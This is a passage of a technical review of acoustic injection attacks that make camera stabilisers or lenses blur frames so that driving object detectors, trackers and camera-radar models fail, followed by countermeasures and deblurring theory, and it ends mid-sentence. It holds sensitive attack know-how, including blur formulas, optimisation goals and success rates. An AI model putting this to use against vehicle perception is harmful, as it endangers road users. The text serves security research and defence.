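ABBA and ABA edit frames in software, so the attacker needs access to the video before it reaches the recogniser. Sound can instead blur the frames as the camera records them. Poltergeist, an attack that Ji and colleagues published in 2021, does this through the image stabiliser, the part of a camera that normally prevents blur.

### From sound to a false correction

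The small motion sensors in a stabilised camera include an accelerometer, which measures acceleration, and a gyroscope, which measures how fast the camera turns. When the gyroscope detects a turn, the stabiliser shifts the lens or the image sensor the other way to keep the picture still during the exposure.

Both sensors measure how far a tiny mass moves on a chip. Sound at the right pitch makes the mass vibrate, so the sensor registers motion even when the camera is still. Earlier studies had shown that carefully shaped sound could control these readings. Ji and colleagues showed that the stabiliser then corrects for a movement that did not happen, which slides the picture across the image sensor while the shutter is open, and that the resulting blur causes the object detector to make a mistake.

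The attack can also work on a moving camera. An ideal stabiliser still cancels the real motion, leaving only the blur from the false motion.

The attack is black-box, but the attacker needs a camera of the same model to learn its exposure time and how its motion sensors behave.

### Linear, radial and rotational blur

Ji and colleagues calculate how far a false reading moves a point in the picture during one exposure:

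linear blur: f a T² / (2u), from a false sideways or vertical acceleration a

radial blur: r a T² / (2u), from a false acceleration a towards or away from the scene

rotational blur: r ω T, from a false roll at speed ω around the line of sight

Here T is the exposure time, f the focal length in pixels, u the distance to the scene and r the point's distance from the centre of the movement. Linear blur moves every point equally. Radial blur stretches the picture along lines through its centre, and rotational blur smears it along arcs.

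If sound makes the gyroscope register a false roll of 0.5 radians per second during a 1/30-second exposure, the stabiliser rotates the picture by 0.5/30 = 0.0167 radians, or about 1 degree. A point 500 pixels from the centre moves by 500 × 0.0167, or about 8 pixels, while the centre stays sharp.

False accelerations have much less effect in these formulas. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a scene 10 metres away, a false acceleration equal to gravity produces only about half a pixel of linear blur in 1/30 second. This assumes that the false movement starts from rest when the shutter opens. If it started earlier, it would already have built up speed, and the blur would be longer until the lens reached the end of its travel.

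False panning or tilting would also produce a nearly linear but much longer blur. Ji and colleagues left these movements out because simulating them requires scenery outside the picture.

Each simulated blurred frame is an equally weighted average of pictures shifted by the three movements combined, with each movement spread evenly over the exposure. This even spacing doesn't quite match the paper's formula for linear blur, since an object accelerating steadily from rest covers only a quarter of the distance in the first half of the time.

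### Results in simulation

The attacker chooses only four numbers: three accelerations and one roll speed. Ji and colleagues searched for them with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of how the detector's scores depend on the blur and uses it to pick the next blur to try. To hide an object, they searched for blur that lowers the detector's confidence in it. To create one, they searched for blur that produces a confident detection overlapping little with the existing boxes. To alter one, they searched for blur that produces a confident wrong label in nearly the same place as the original box. In each case they also tried to keep the blur small.

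Simulations of the attack used 200 pictures from each of two driving datasets, BDD100K and KITTI. They targeted three versions of the detector YOLO, Faster R-CNN, and the detector from Baidu's Apollo driving system. Hiding a chosen object succeeded every time. Depending on the detector and dataset, creating an object of any kind succeeded in 69.5% to 97.9% of attempts, and changing an object's label to any other label succeeded in 67.0% to 99.6%.

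Attacks succeeded much less often when the attacker wanted a particular result. Creating an object of a chosen class worked in 16.6% to 46.2% of attempts, and changing an object to a chosen class worked in 16.6% to 34.1%. Cars were usually the easiest objects to create, with success rates of 57.5% to 90.5%, while creating stop signs worked in at most 16.5% of attempts. A blurred patch of road probably resembles a car more often than it resembles a stop sign.

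The perfect score for hiding objects is less impressive than it looks, because Ji and colleagues did not compare their optimised blur with unoptimised blur of the same length. In their preliminary trial, YOLO detected a car with 99.7% confidence but failed to detect it after they added a medium horizontal blur with an ordinary photo editor.

### Results on the road

For the road test, Ji and colleagues mounted a phone in a car to serve as its camera, placed a speaker about 10 cm from the phone and drove through a city at 20 to 30 km/h. For each attack, they photographed the scene, calculated a suitable blur, played the sound through the speaker and filmed for five seconds. They ran the resulting 12 videos, each with 150 frames, through Faster R-CNN. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each attack succeeded.

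| Scene | Hiding | Creating | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | person, 98.1 | truck, 17.1 | car to bus, 81.4 |
| City crossroads | car, 100 | bus, 75.7 | car to boat, 54.4 |
| Tunnel | car, 100 | truck, 43.9 | traffic light to person, 15.0 |
| Campus road | car, 95.2 | person, 37.9 | car to person, 21.7 |
| Average | 98.3 | 43.7 | 43.1 |

Each scene's result comes from a single video, and neighbouring frames look alike, so the evidence is closer to 12 attempts than to 1,800. Ji and colleagues also give no detection rate for the same drives without sound. At these speeds the car travels roughly 30 to 40 metres in five seconds, and the detector could lose some objects over that distance even without an attack.

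Tests of a later attack, *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023), provide something closer to a control. The attack uses a printed patch that looks harmless to a detector until sound makes the camera blur it. With the patch on a stop sign, the detector missed the sign in at least 96% of frames at a slow driving speed. With a similar level of sound but no patch, it missed the sign in only 3.3% of frames, even in the most successful run of 150. The researchers chose that blur because it was easy to produce and didn't tune it to hide a bare sign, so Poltergeist's higher rate could come from its tuning, a longer blur or the different objects it hid.

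The road results are also limited by the short distance to the speaker. Zhu and colleagues later attacked a moving vehicle from the roadside at up to 6 metres, although creating a false object became less reliable beyond 5 metres. They too used phones as the vehicle's camera. Ji and colleagues did not attack a camera built into a real autonomous vehicle, and wrote that it was unclear which products were at risk. They also simulated a stabiliser that responds instantly and exactly, whereas real ones use more complicated control software.

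The journal version, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (2023), extends the attack to two lane detectors, UFLD and LaneAF. A lane detection error could make a car steer wrongly even if the car detects every object.

### Why vibration leaves a double edge

Poltergeist's formulas treat the false reading as constant during an exposure. Zhu and colleagues point out that a constant reading is hard to maintain over many frames, because small timing errors make it drift. They used a false movement that follows a sine wave instead.

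Sound can make a camera's stabiliser move the lens at a much lower frequency than the sound itself. The motion sensor takes readings at fixed intervals, and a vibration too fast for those intervals appears in the readings as a slower one, much as the spokes of a fast wheel seem to turn slowly on film.

Let the picture's displacement be s = A sin(ωt), where A is the amplitude, or half the width of the full swing. Each position's weight in the blur kernel is the share of the exposure that the picture spends there. The picture's speed at position s is ω√(A² − s²). It passes each position twice per cycle, and a cycle lasts 2π/ω, which gives

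k(s) = 2 / [(2π/ω) × ω√(A² − s²)] = 1 / (π√(A² − s²)), for s between −A and A

The image's displacement s follows the arcsine distribution, which is heaviest at the two ends of the swing. The image is in the outer strips, where s is beyond 0.9 of the amplitude A on either side, for 29% of the exposure, and in a central strip of the same total width for only 6%. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* describes the result as a double edge or ghost image, unlike the even smear from steady motion.

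The transfer function follows from the Fourier transform of this kernel:

H(f) = J₀(2πfA)

J₀ is the Bessel function of order zero, which starts at 1 and oscillates around zero, gradually shrinking. The formula is exact if the whole picture moves together along a straight line and the exposure covers a whole number of cycles, wherever in the cycle the shutter opens. If the exposure covers many cycles, an incomplete one at the end makes little difference. But if it covers only a small part of one cycle, the picture's speed may hardly change, and the kernel is then close to the box produced by steady motion.

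The next table compares how much contrast remains after a swing 5 pixels wide from end to end (A = 2.5) and after the 5-pixel box blur.

| Stripes repeat every | Steady motion | Vibration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 65% | 47% |
| 5 pixels | 0 | 30%, light and dark swapped |
| 3.3 pixels | 25%, light and dark swapped | 27%, light and dark swapped |
| 2.5 pixels | 0 | 22% |
| 2 pixels | 20% | 20% |

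Vibration also removes some patterns completely, but different ones than steady motion does. Its first zero is at a frequency of 0.383/A, which here corresponds to stripes that repeat every 6.5 pixels. Restoration software that models the motion as steady would therefore place the zeros at the wrong frequencies.

Zhu and colleagues estimated kernels from real attacks by finding those that best turned sharp pictures into the blurred ones the camera took. They kept only the strength and direction of the blur from these estimates and used the sine-wave model for the rest. Their measurements therefore show that sound can produce a usable blur, but they do not directly confirm the arcsine shape.

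### Simulated sound against multi-object trackers

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) uses the vibration model in FADE, a white-box attack on trackers that follow many people at once. These trackers carry a stored description of each person from frame to frame. One version of FADE corrupts the descriptions so that the tracker no longer links a person to the same person in earlier frames. The other floods the tracker with false tracks, which compete with real people for its limited places.

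FADE has a digital form, which adds noise to the pixels, and an acoustic form, which can adjust only the size, direction and timing of a simulated vibration. The table shows only the acoustic results, on a standard set of street videos (MOT17) and a more crowded one (MOT20). The score is HOTA, which combines how well a tracker finds people with how well it tells them apart.

| Tracker | MOT17, clean | Memory attack | Flooding attack | MOT20, clean | Memory attack | Flooding attack |
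|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 45.1 | 52.7 | 55.1 | 36.2 | 50.5 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 58.4 | 56.6 | 69.6 | 62.3 | 59.2 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 49.0 | 48.9 | 62.5 | 55.0 | 48.9 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 57.4 |

The losses range from 4.6 to 18.9 points. The worst case was MOTR on the crowded videos, where the part of the score that measures identities fell from 75.9 to 39.7, while the part that measures detection fell only from 40.6 to 34.1. The tracker still found most of the people but confused their identities. In one example clip, it had not recovered the original identities 15 frames after the blur.

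MOTRv2 and CO-MOT lost fewer points than MOTR under the memory attack. The paper attributes this to stronger detectors, which filter out some of the blur before it reaches the tracker's memory.

On a sample of MOT17 clips, 100 rounds of search lowered MOTR's score from 52.0 to 39.9, but it is unclear how much of that drop came from optimising the blur. The search starts with the smallest allowed vibration and can enlarge it as it goes, so a larger vibration with no further tuning might have caused much of the drop. A random vibration of the same size would have been a useful control.

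The simulation is also coarse, averaging ten shifted copies of the frame spaced evenly in time over one cycle. If the cycle starts at the midpoint of the swing, the ten copies fall on five positions, each with a weight of 1/5. This approximates the arcsine kernel well enough for a small vibration, but a large one produces separate ghost images where a real camera would record a continuous streak. FADE allows displacements of up to 3% of the picture's width, or about 58 pixels in a frame 1,920 pixels wide, so the gaps between the images could be wide. The vibration limits come from measurements on real cameras, but the paper did not test the attack on one.

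### A webcam without a stabiliser

Sound can also shake parts of a camera directly. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) tested this at Los Alamos National Laboratory with an ordinary webcam without a stabiliser. They fixed it rigidly to a speaker and pointed it at a monitor showing 100 photographs, one at a time. They then played audible tones and ran the recordings through YOLO11, a newer version of the detector that Poltergeist targeted.

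At the most disruptive pitches, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and average confidence by more than 7%. The detector missed some objects, mislabelled others, and occasionally detected objects that weren't there. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues suspect the cause is the webcam's autofocus lens, which is lightweight and can move freely enough to vibrate.

The reported detection rate is the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, which makes it a poor measure of missed objects. Suppose YOLO11 detects ten objects in a clear picture and eight meet that threshold, for a rate of 80%. If blur removes the two weakest detections, the rate rises to 100%. The reported drop could therefore understate how many objects the blur hides from the model.

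The set-up favoured the attacker. The speaker shook the webcam through a solid mount, so the test gives no evidence about airborne sound. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues argue that lower-pitched sound should carry further than the ultrasound used in earlier attacks and bend more easily around obstacles, but they did not test an attack from a distance. They used only one camera model.

### Does radar compensate for a blurred camera?

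Ji and colleagues suggested combining the camera with other sensors, so that an attacker would have to deceive several at once. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined five models that combine a camera with radar. They added Poltergeist's types of blur to the front-camera pictures in nuScenes, a driving dataset, and left the radar data unchanged. The blur had fixed strengths and was not optimised against the models, so the test used ordinary motion blur.

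The next table shows the mean average precision of two detection models and the average error, in metres, of a model that estimates distances. Each entry gives the result at the mildest blur, then at the strongest.

| Blur | RADIANT, detection | CRN, detection | Cam&mmWave, distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 47.3 | 2.0 |
| Vertical | 29.0, 27.2 | 40.7, 35.4 | 7.2, 10.4 |
| Horizontal | 31.0, 27.1 | 40.6, 35.3 | 5.0, 9.1 |
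| Radial | 27.6, 27.1 | 37.0, 35.4 | 8.4, 9.9 |
| Rotational | 27.9, 27.1 | 37.6, 35.8 | 7.1, 9.0 |

Radar did not prevent the damage. Even mild vertical blur more than tripled the distance error, although radar measures distance directly. The models seem to use radar mainly to refine detections from the camera images. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues removed 70% of the radar points instead of blurring the images, and CRN's score fell only from 57.5 to 55.9.

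The detection scores stop falling at almost the same level for every type of blur, about 27 for RADIANT and 35 for CRN. A likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues blurred only one of the six cameras that nuScenes has around the car. The strongest blur may have made the front camera almost useless while the other five kept detecting objects. If so, detection in front of the car fell by more than the overall score, which dropped by about a quarter.

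The study also has no camera-only models for comparison, so it cannot measure how much radar may have reduced the damage from blur. Zhou and colleagues propose that a car estimate how reliable each sensor is and rely less on one that disagrees with the others, but they have not yet tested this.

### Countermeasures

A defence can interrupt the attack at any point between the sound and the car's decision. The table lists each weakness with a proposed remedy and the evidence for that remedy.

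| Weakness | Countermeasure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reaches the motion sensor | Shielding with metal-fibre fabric or tiny sound-blocking structures | Proposed by Ji and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, without a test |
| The sensor's electronics turn fast vibration into a plausible slow movement | A filter that removes fast vibration before the sensor takes its readings | Proposed by the same two groups, without a test |
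| The camera has no way to notice an attack | A microphone that listens for suspicious sound | Proposed by Ji and colleagues, without a test |
| The detector relies on the blurred picture | Compression, noise or smoothing before detection | Tested by Zhu and colleagues on their patch attack; strong settings helped but also harmed normal detection |
| The car relies on the camera | Radar or other sensors | Tested by Zhou and colleagues with radar, which did not prevent large losses |

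The filter has to act before the sensor takes its readings. Sampling turns the vibration into a slow wave that looks like real camera movement, so a later filter that removed it would also remove movements the stabiliser needs to correct. Shielding avoids this problem, but it has to keep out sound without adding too much weight or trapping heat.

Another option is to check the motion sensor against the video. *Banshee* (2026), which describes an acoustic attack on cameras in motorised stabilising mounts, proposes estimating the camera's movement from successive frames and comparing it with the sensor's readings. The two normally agree but diverge under attack. The check needs only new software. It may work less well against a vibration that returns the picture to the same place for every frame, because successive frames would then show little movement.

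After detecting an attack, the system could limit how fast the mount turns. *Banshee* reports that this limit lowered the attack's success rate, making it one of the few sensor-level countermeasures with experimental support. However, the attack swings the whole camera much further than it would move in a typical blur, so the result may not apply to a small lens inside a phone.

Ji and colleagues also suggest deblurring the frames with software that uses only the pixels. Software that takes the camera's path from the motion sensor could base its correction on the false reading.

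FADE tested colour changes, added noise and slight smoothing as defences, but only against the digital form of the attack, so its results provide little guidance on blur caused by sound. Smoothing can weaken fine adversarial noise, but it removes still more detail from a frame that sound has already blurred.

A shorter exposure reduces the blur. At 1/1000 second, the false roll of 0.5 radians a second moves a point 500 pixels from the centre by only a quarter of a pixel, compared with 8 pixels at 1/30 second. But a short exposure also makes the picture darker or noisier, and it makes a rolling shutter vulnerable to flickering-light attacks. Switching the stabiliser off would stop Poltergeist completely, but ordinary bumps in the road would blur more frames, and the Los Alamos test suggests that sound might still shake the lens.

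## Restoring a frame when the blur kernel is known

Non-blind deconvolution recovers a sharp image from a blurred one when the blur kernel is known, perhaps because the camera recorded its own movement. An attacker has no reason to reveal the kernel, so a real defence usually has to estimate it. The known-kernel case still sets a limit on what that defence can restore, because an estimated kernel will not bring back detail that the correct kernel cannot.

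### Dividing by the transfer function

Convolution multiplies the contrast of each stripe pattern by the transfer function H. With capital letters for Fourier transforms, the blurred frame at frequency f is

Y(f) = H(f) X(f) + N(f)

where X is the sharp picture and N the noise. The simplest restoration divides by H:

X̂(f) = Y(f) / H(f) = X(f) + N(f) / H(f)

The estimate X̂ is exact if there is no noise and H is never zero. If there is noise, dividing by H amplifies it where H is small, by a factor of 20 where H is 0.05.

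A 5-pixel box blur reduces stripes that repeat every 5.2 pixels to about one-twentieth of their strength. Suppose the stripes have a strength of 40 brightness levels and the noise at the same frequency has a strength of 4. The blur leaves the stripes at about 2 levels, which is weaker than the noise. Dividing by the blur's frequency response restores the stripes to 40 levels but also raises the noise to about 80.

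### The Wiener filter

The Wiener filter, which Norbert Wiener published in 1949, amplifies a frequency less when noise dominates it:

X̂(f) = H*(f) Y(f) / (|H(f)|² + K(f))

K is the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the noise power divided by the power of the sharp picture at that frequency. H* is the complex conjugate of H and equals H for a symmetrical kernel. In the example, K is (4/40)² = 0.01, so the filter multiplies the frame at that frequency by 0.05 / (0.0025 + 0.01) = 4. The result contains 16 levels of noise and 8 levels of the stripes, which is 20% of the stripes' original strength.

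The filter fails to recover 32 levels of the stripes and adds 16 of noise, for a combined error of √(32² + 16²), or about 36 levels. Plain division has an error of 80. Leaving the stripes out would give an error of 40, so the filter is only slightly better than omitting them.

The next table uses the same noise-to-signal ratio of 0.01 throughout.

| Contrast left by the blur | Division: noise multiplied by | Wiener: noise multiplied by | Wiener: signal recovered |
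|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 25% | 4 | 3.4 | 86% |
| 5% | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Unlike plain division, the Wiener filter accounts for noise. It assumes that the noise is independent of the picture and that K is known at every frequency. *DELAD* (2022) describes the filter as assuming Gaussian noise, but its derivation uses only the noise's power. Assuming that both the picture and the noise are Gaussian supports a stronger claim, that no other method has a smaller average squared error.

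In practice nobody knows K exactly, and many programs use one constant for all frequencies. *Decoding Motion-Blurred QR Codes* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2026) usually sets it to 0.001. Its test used 100 synthetic images of blurred QR codes with added noise, defocus and compression. Standard decoders read 31 of the codes directly and 83 after restoration with the true motion.

### What an exact zero leaves

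At frequencies where the transfer function is exactly zero, the blurred frame contains only noise, so the Wiener filter outputs zero. For example, if a fence's slats repeat every 5 pixels, a 5-pixel box blur turns all but the ends of the fence plain grey, and restoration software has to use other information to recover the slats.

Another frame can supply them if its blur is different. For two aligned frames of the same scene with equal noise, the filter becomes

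X̂ = (H₁* Y₁ + H₂* Y₂) / (|H₁|² + |H₂|² + K)

If the first frame has lost the pattern and the second keeps 25% of its contrast, the filter recovers 86% of the pattern, all from the second frame.

If an attacker uses the accumulation weights to erase a pattern from a frame, even a defender who knows the kernel perfectly can't recover the pattern from that frame.

### Richardson-Lucy iteration

Light arrives as photons, so even a perfect sensor records some random variation. Photon counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If a pixel receives 100 photons on average, the count typically varies by 10, or 10%, while an average of 10,000 varies by 100, or 1%. The Richardson-Lucy algorithm, which William Richardson and Leon Lucy developed independently in the 1970s, assumes this kind of noise.

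The algorithm starts with a guess, often the blurred frame itself, and corrects it repeatedly:

xₜ₊₁(u) = xₜ(u) · Σₛ k(s) · y(u + s) / ŷₜ(u + s), where ŷₜ = k * xₜ

Here ŷₜ is the blurred frame that the current guess would produce. For each blurred pixel that received light from pixel u, the algorithm divides the recorded brightness by the predicted brightness. It then averages these ratios with the kernel's weights and multiplies the guess at u by the result. If the current value at u is 100 and the five equally weighted ratios are 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, their average is 1.1 and the new value is 110. A positive guess can never turn negative, which is appropriate because brightness can't be negative.

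Division and the Wiener filter need a single kernel for the whole picture, but Richardson-Lucy also works when each pixel has its own. Some of these uneven blurs can be simplified first. Zeng and colleagues point out that rotation or zoom around a fixed centre becomes a shift in log-polar coordinates, which describe each point by its angle and the logarithm of its distance from the centre. The rotational and radial blurs in Poltergeist would then become ordinary convolutions if each occurs alone and its centre stays still.

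*Photon-Limited Blind Deconvolution using Unsupervised Iterative Kernel Estimation* (2022) notes that the algorithm converges to the maximum-likelihood picture, the one most likely to have produced the recorded frame. A picture that fits the frame this closely also fits its noise, so users stop the algorithm early or add a prior, a mathematical preference for plausible pictures.

### A prior that favours sharp edges

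Most neighbouring pixels in a photograph differ only slightly, while a few differ greatly at the edges of objects. In 2009, Krishnan and Fergus, in *Fast Image Deconvolution using Hyper-Laplacian Priors*, used this fact to look for the picture x that minimises

(λ/2) Σᵤ [(k * x)(u) − y(u)]² + Σᵤ ( |∂ₕx(u)|^α + |∂ᵥx(u)|^α )

The first sum measures how much the picture, when blurred again, differs from the recorded frame. It squares the errors because the method assumes Gaussian noise of equal strength in every pixel. The second sum penalises the differences ∂ₕx and ∂ᵥx between horizontally and vertically neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the balance between the two sums.

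The exponent α determines how heavily the prior penalises sharp edges relative to gradual ramps. Consider a rise of 100 brightness levels, either as one jump or as ten steps of 10. With α = 2, the penalty is 10,000 for the jump and 1,000 for the steps, so the soft ramp is more probable under the prior. With α = 1, both penalties are 100. With α = 2/3, the penalty is 21.5 for the jump and 46.4 for the steps, so the sharp edge is more probable. Values between 0.5 and 0.8 typically fit photographs.

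Exponents below 1 make the search harder because it can stop at a solution that isn't the best. Krishnan and Fergus alternate between two easier steps. The first adjusts each brightness difference separately with a lookup table, and the second solves for the whole picture in the Fourier domain. Their method took under 3 seconds for a one-megapixel picture, while an earlier method of similar quality took about 20 minutes.

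Several methods were tested on seven photographs with real camera-shake kernels, 1% Gaussian noise and a slightly wrong kernel. The table gives the average improvement in signal-to-noise ratio for one kernel 19 pixels wide.

| Method | Gain in decibels | Squared error divided by about |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson-Lucy | 3.67 | 2.3 |
| Gradient prior, α = 2 | 6.14 | 4.1 |
| Gradient prior, α = 1 | 8.58 | 7.2 |
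| Gradient prior, α = 2/3 | 8.93 | 7.8 |

Most of the improvement came from lowering the exponent from 2 to 1. Richardson-Lucy was at a disadvantage because the test used Gaussian noise. Krishnan and Fergus also chose the strength of each prior by comparing results with the true picture, which a real system can't do.

At a zero of the transfer function, the choice between possible pictures depends entirely on the prior. The prior works well for an isolated edge, because the surviving frequencies show where the edge is and, of the pictures that fit them, a sharp step has the lowest penalty. It works badly for the blurred fence, which it restores as a plain wall because a wall has no brightness differences to penalise. Cho, Zitnick and colleagues report in *Image restoration by matching gradient distributions* that sparse gradient priors typically remove texture and leave smooth patches. The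 restored frame may therefore look cleaner but give a recogniser less information to use.

### Clipped highlights and ringing

All these methods assume that the frame is a blurred picture plus noise. A bright lamp breaks that assumption because a sensor pixel can record only a limited amount of light. Whyte, Sivic and Zisserman (2014), in *Deblurring Shaken and Partially Saturated Images*, describe the recorded value as

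y = min(k * x + n, 1)

with the sensor's limit set to 1. Suppose a headlamp 3 pixels wide is ten times brighter than this limit and everything around it is black. A 5-pixel blur should produce the values 2, 4, 6, 6, 6, 4 and 2, but the sensor records seven ones.

For a 5-pixel box blur, software can undo the convolution exactly by working along the row:

x(u) = x(u − 5) + 5 [y(u) − y(u − 1)]

This formula recovers three pixels of brightness 10 from the unclipped values. When the seven values are clipped to 1, it produces 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, −5, 0, 0, 5, 0, −5 and so on to the end of the row. These false light and dark bands are called ringing. They repeat every 5 pixels because a 5-pixel blur erases such a pattern, so the blurred frame can't be used to rule it out.

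More careful methods produce weaker ringing, but at the same kinds of frequencies. Whyte and colleagues show that the ringing appears at frequencies where the kernel's transfer function is small. Gradient priors suppress fine ripples well because neighbouring pixels in them differ strongly, but they hardly penalise broader ripples, where the differences are small.

Ignoring the clipped pixels seems an obvious remedy. *Handling Outliers in Non-Blind Image Deconvolution* (Cho, Wang and Lee, 2011) uses a blur model that accounts for outliers such as clipped pixels. The method blurs its current estimate of the sharp image, finds the pixels that would exceed the sensor's limit, and leaves them out of the next step.

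Whyte and colleagues found that removing only the clipped pixels may not be enough to prevent ringing. They ran 1,000 rounds of Richardson-Lucy on a synthetic picture from three different starting guesses. With all the pixels included, ringing appeared every time. With the clipped pixels removed, it disappeared only when the algorithm started from the true sharp picture. When they removed every pixel the bright spots had affected, including unclipped ones, ringing almost vanished from all three starts. The blurred picture contains too little information to estimate a bright spot's true brightness, and the error spreads to other pixels. Their final method therefore estimates the darker parts of the picture without using any pixel the bright spots have affected.

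Researchers are still working on how to deblur frames with saturated pixels. *Deep Plug-and-Play Nighttime Non-Blind Deblurring With Saturated Pixel Handling Schemes* (2024) describes a mask that scales predicted values back to the sensor's limit without a hand-set threshold. *Saturation-Aware Space-Variant Blind Image Deblurring* (2026) first estimates how bright the clipped pixels really were, then estimates the kernel. Both methods matter for driving at night, when long exposures and bright lamps occur together.

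### The camera's tone curve

A camera's tone curve causes ringing even when no pixel is clipped. Across a black-to-white edge with a 5-pixel blur, the light rises evenly through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but the sRGB curve stores these values as 0.48, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.91. If software applies the exact inverse of the blur to the stored values, the white side of the edge becomes 2.42, 0.90, 0.66, 0.54 and 0.47, repeating every 5 pixels, when every value should be 1.

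The remedy is to convert stored pixel values back to amounts of light before deblurring, as Zeng and colleagues do. This requires knowing the camera's response curve, and it can't recover detail lost to rounding and video compression.

### Background at the edge of a moving object

The third failure occurs where a moving object covers and uncovers its background. Raskar and colleagues add the background as a separate term. In this report's notation:

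y(u) = (k * x)(u) + a(u) b(u) + n(u)

Here x is the image of the moving object on black, b is the still background, and a(u) is the share of the exposure during which the background is visible at pixel u. At the first pixel of a car's 5-pixel smear, a(u) is four fifths. If deblurring software treats all the light at that pixel as coming from the car, the error spreads along the whole line of motion.

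If an object is longer than its blur, the background affects only the two ends of the smear, and some simple assumptions about the background help. Raskar and colleagues recovered a partly hidden face by assuming that each pair of neighbouring background pixels had the same colour. If the object is narrower than its blur, like a thin signpost crossing the picture quickly, every smeared pixel contains some background. Any change to the object can then be offset by a change to the background, so the frame has no unique solution. In video, an earlier frame may show the background without the object.

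Blur can also help software recover the part of an object hidden behind an obstacle. If a car passes behind a pole and its blur is longer than the pole is wide, light from every part of the car reaches some pixel beside the pole. Raskar and colleagues used this to restore the hidden part of a car.

Some recent methods do not handle moving edges. Zeng and colleagues assume that no object covers or uncovers another, which is reasonable for a flat printed code but not for a busy street.

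### A slightly wrong kernel

If the true blur is 20 pixels long and the software assumes 21, the true transfer function first reaches zero at 1/20 cycles per pixel and the assumed one at 1/21. Between these frequencies, the two functions have opposite signs, so the restoration swaps light and dark in patterns at those frequencies. Near 1/21, the software also divides by nearly zero, although the blurred frame still contains about 5% of the original pattern's contrast. Whyte and colleagues note that the resulting ringing appears where the assumed transfer function is small, regardless of the true one's value.

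A kernel with the wrong shape can do more harm. If sound shakes the picture over a width of 5 pixels but the defender assumes steady motion over 5 pixels, the defender expects stripes that repeat every 5.2 pixels to keep 5% of their contrast. The vibration leaves 26%, with light and dark swapped. The Wiener filter in the earlier example multiplies this by 4, so the restored frame shows the stripes at full strength but reversed. Plain division would make them more than five times too strong.

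Zeng and colleagues measured how wrong the assumed blur can be before a restored QR code becomes unreadable. They blurred synthetic codes with known motion, restored them using the wrong length or direction, and checked whether decoders could still read them. For the longer steady movements, such as a slide of four modules (the small squares in the code), decoding failed once the assumed length was off by 8% to 11%. Four modules covered at least 32 pixels, so the margin was about 3 pixels. The assumed direction could be off by 5 degrees for a four-module slide, compared with 13 degrees for a two-module slide.

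Errors that are tolerable individually can make a code unreadable when combined. When Zeng and colleagues combined the largest tolerable errors for the larger steady slides, zooms and rotations, at most 13% of the combinations left the code readable. Much larger errors were tolerable when the motion accelerated. If the speed rose 5.7-fold during the exposure, the software could underestimate the length by 61% or more and still recover a readable code. Acceleration probably helps because unequal kernel weights fill in the zeros in the spectrum of steady blur. These margins apply to black-and-white codes with built-in error correction, so they may not hold for street scenes.

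Newer methods often try to correct the kernel or avoid inverting it. *CAR-Net* (2025) corrects a slightly wrong blur angle for rotating scenes. *DeepRFTv2* (2025) describes networks that use an estimated kernel only as extra information, because inverting a wrong one creates visible errors.

### Coded exposure

Raskar and colleagues divided a 200-millisecond exposure into 52 equal slots and opened the shutter in 26 of them, in an irregular pattern. They chose the pattern by searching about 3 million candidates for one whose transfer function stays well above zero and varies little.

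In one calculation for an object 300 pixels long, restoring ordinary blur multiplies the noise by up to 96, while restoring coded blur multiplies it by at most 8.8. Coding the blur also halves the light, which the two figures appear to leave out, since they fit kernels whose weights each sum to one. With half the light, fixed electronic noise is twice as large relative to the signal, which raises 8.8 to about 18.

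Ben-Ezra (2015), in *Light Efficient Flutter Shutter*, points out that long exposures are needed because light is scarce, but judges the coded shutter's loss of light worthwhile. Opening the shutter for a single slot instead leaves equally little blur but collects only 1/52 of the light. Compared with an ordinary exposure, this makes fixed electronic noise 52 times worse, a much larger increase than with the coded shutter. Photon noise changes only with the square root of the light, so the single slot makes it about 7 times worse, compared with 12 times for the coded exposure after restoration. By this calculation, coding helps moving objects mainly in dim scenes, where electronic noise dominates. It always gives the still parts of the picture more light than the single slot does.

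The shutter pattern also has to suit the motion. Software can't undo the blur within one slot, so a 193-pixel blur recorded in 52 slots lost fine details that survived a 44-pixel blur. *MoTDiff* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to estimate the motion path from one blurred picture, then chooses a shutter pattern for the next exposure. In simulation, plain inverse filtering left a typical error of about 26 brightness levels without a pattern, 15 or 16 with earlier patterns and 12.5 with the *MoTDiff* pattern. The test assumed that the camera repeats exactly the same movement, which a shaking hand or an attacker is unlikely to do.

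*Motion Deblurring using Spatiotemporal Phase Aperture Coding* (2020) covers a different approach, which moves the sensor during the exposure so that objects at different speeds have nearly the same blur kernel. The shutter can stay open throughout, so this method doesn't lose light.

Fast vibration could make a coded shutter useless. If the image completes whole oscillations within each open slot, every slot records the same blur kernel, with peaks at both ends. Adding the slots together leaves the kernel's shape and spectral zeros unchanged, so the shutter blocks half the light without making the frame easier to restore.

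## Estimating an unknown blur kernel

Blind deconvolution estimates both the blur kernel and the sharp picture from the blurred frame. A one-million-pixel frame provides one million brightness values, but the sharp picture alone has that many unknowns, and the kernel adds perhaps several hundred more.

Many pairs of picture and kernel fit the same frame. A grey ramp five pixels wide could be a sharp edge with a 5-pixel blur, or the soft edge of a shadow filmed by a still camera. The second kind of explanation, called the no-blur solution, works for any frame. It assumes that the scene looked exactly like the frame and that the kernel is a single weight of 1, which leaves every pixel unchanged. This solution fits the frame perfectly but removes no blur.

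### Why the blurred picture often wins

An obvious approach is to take the gradient prior from the known-kernel case and search for the kernel as well:
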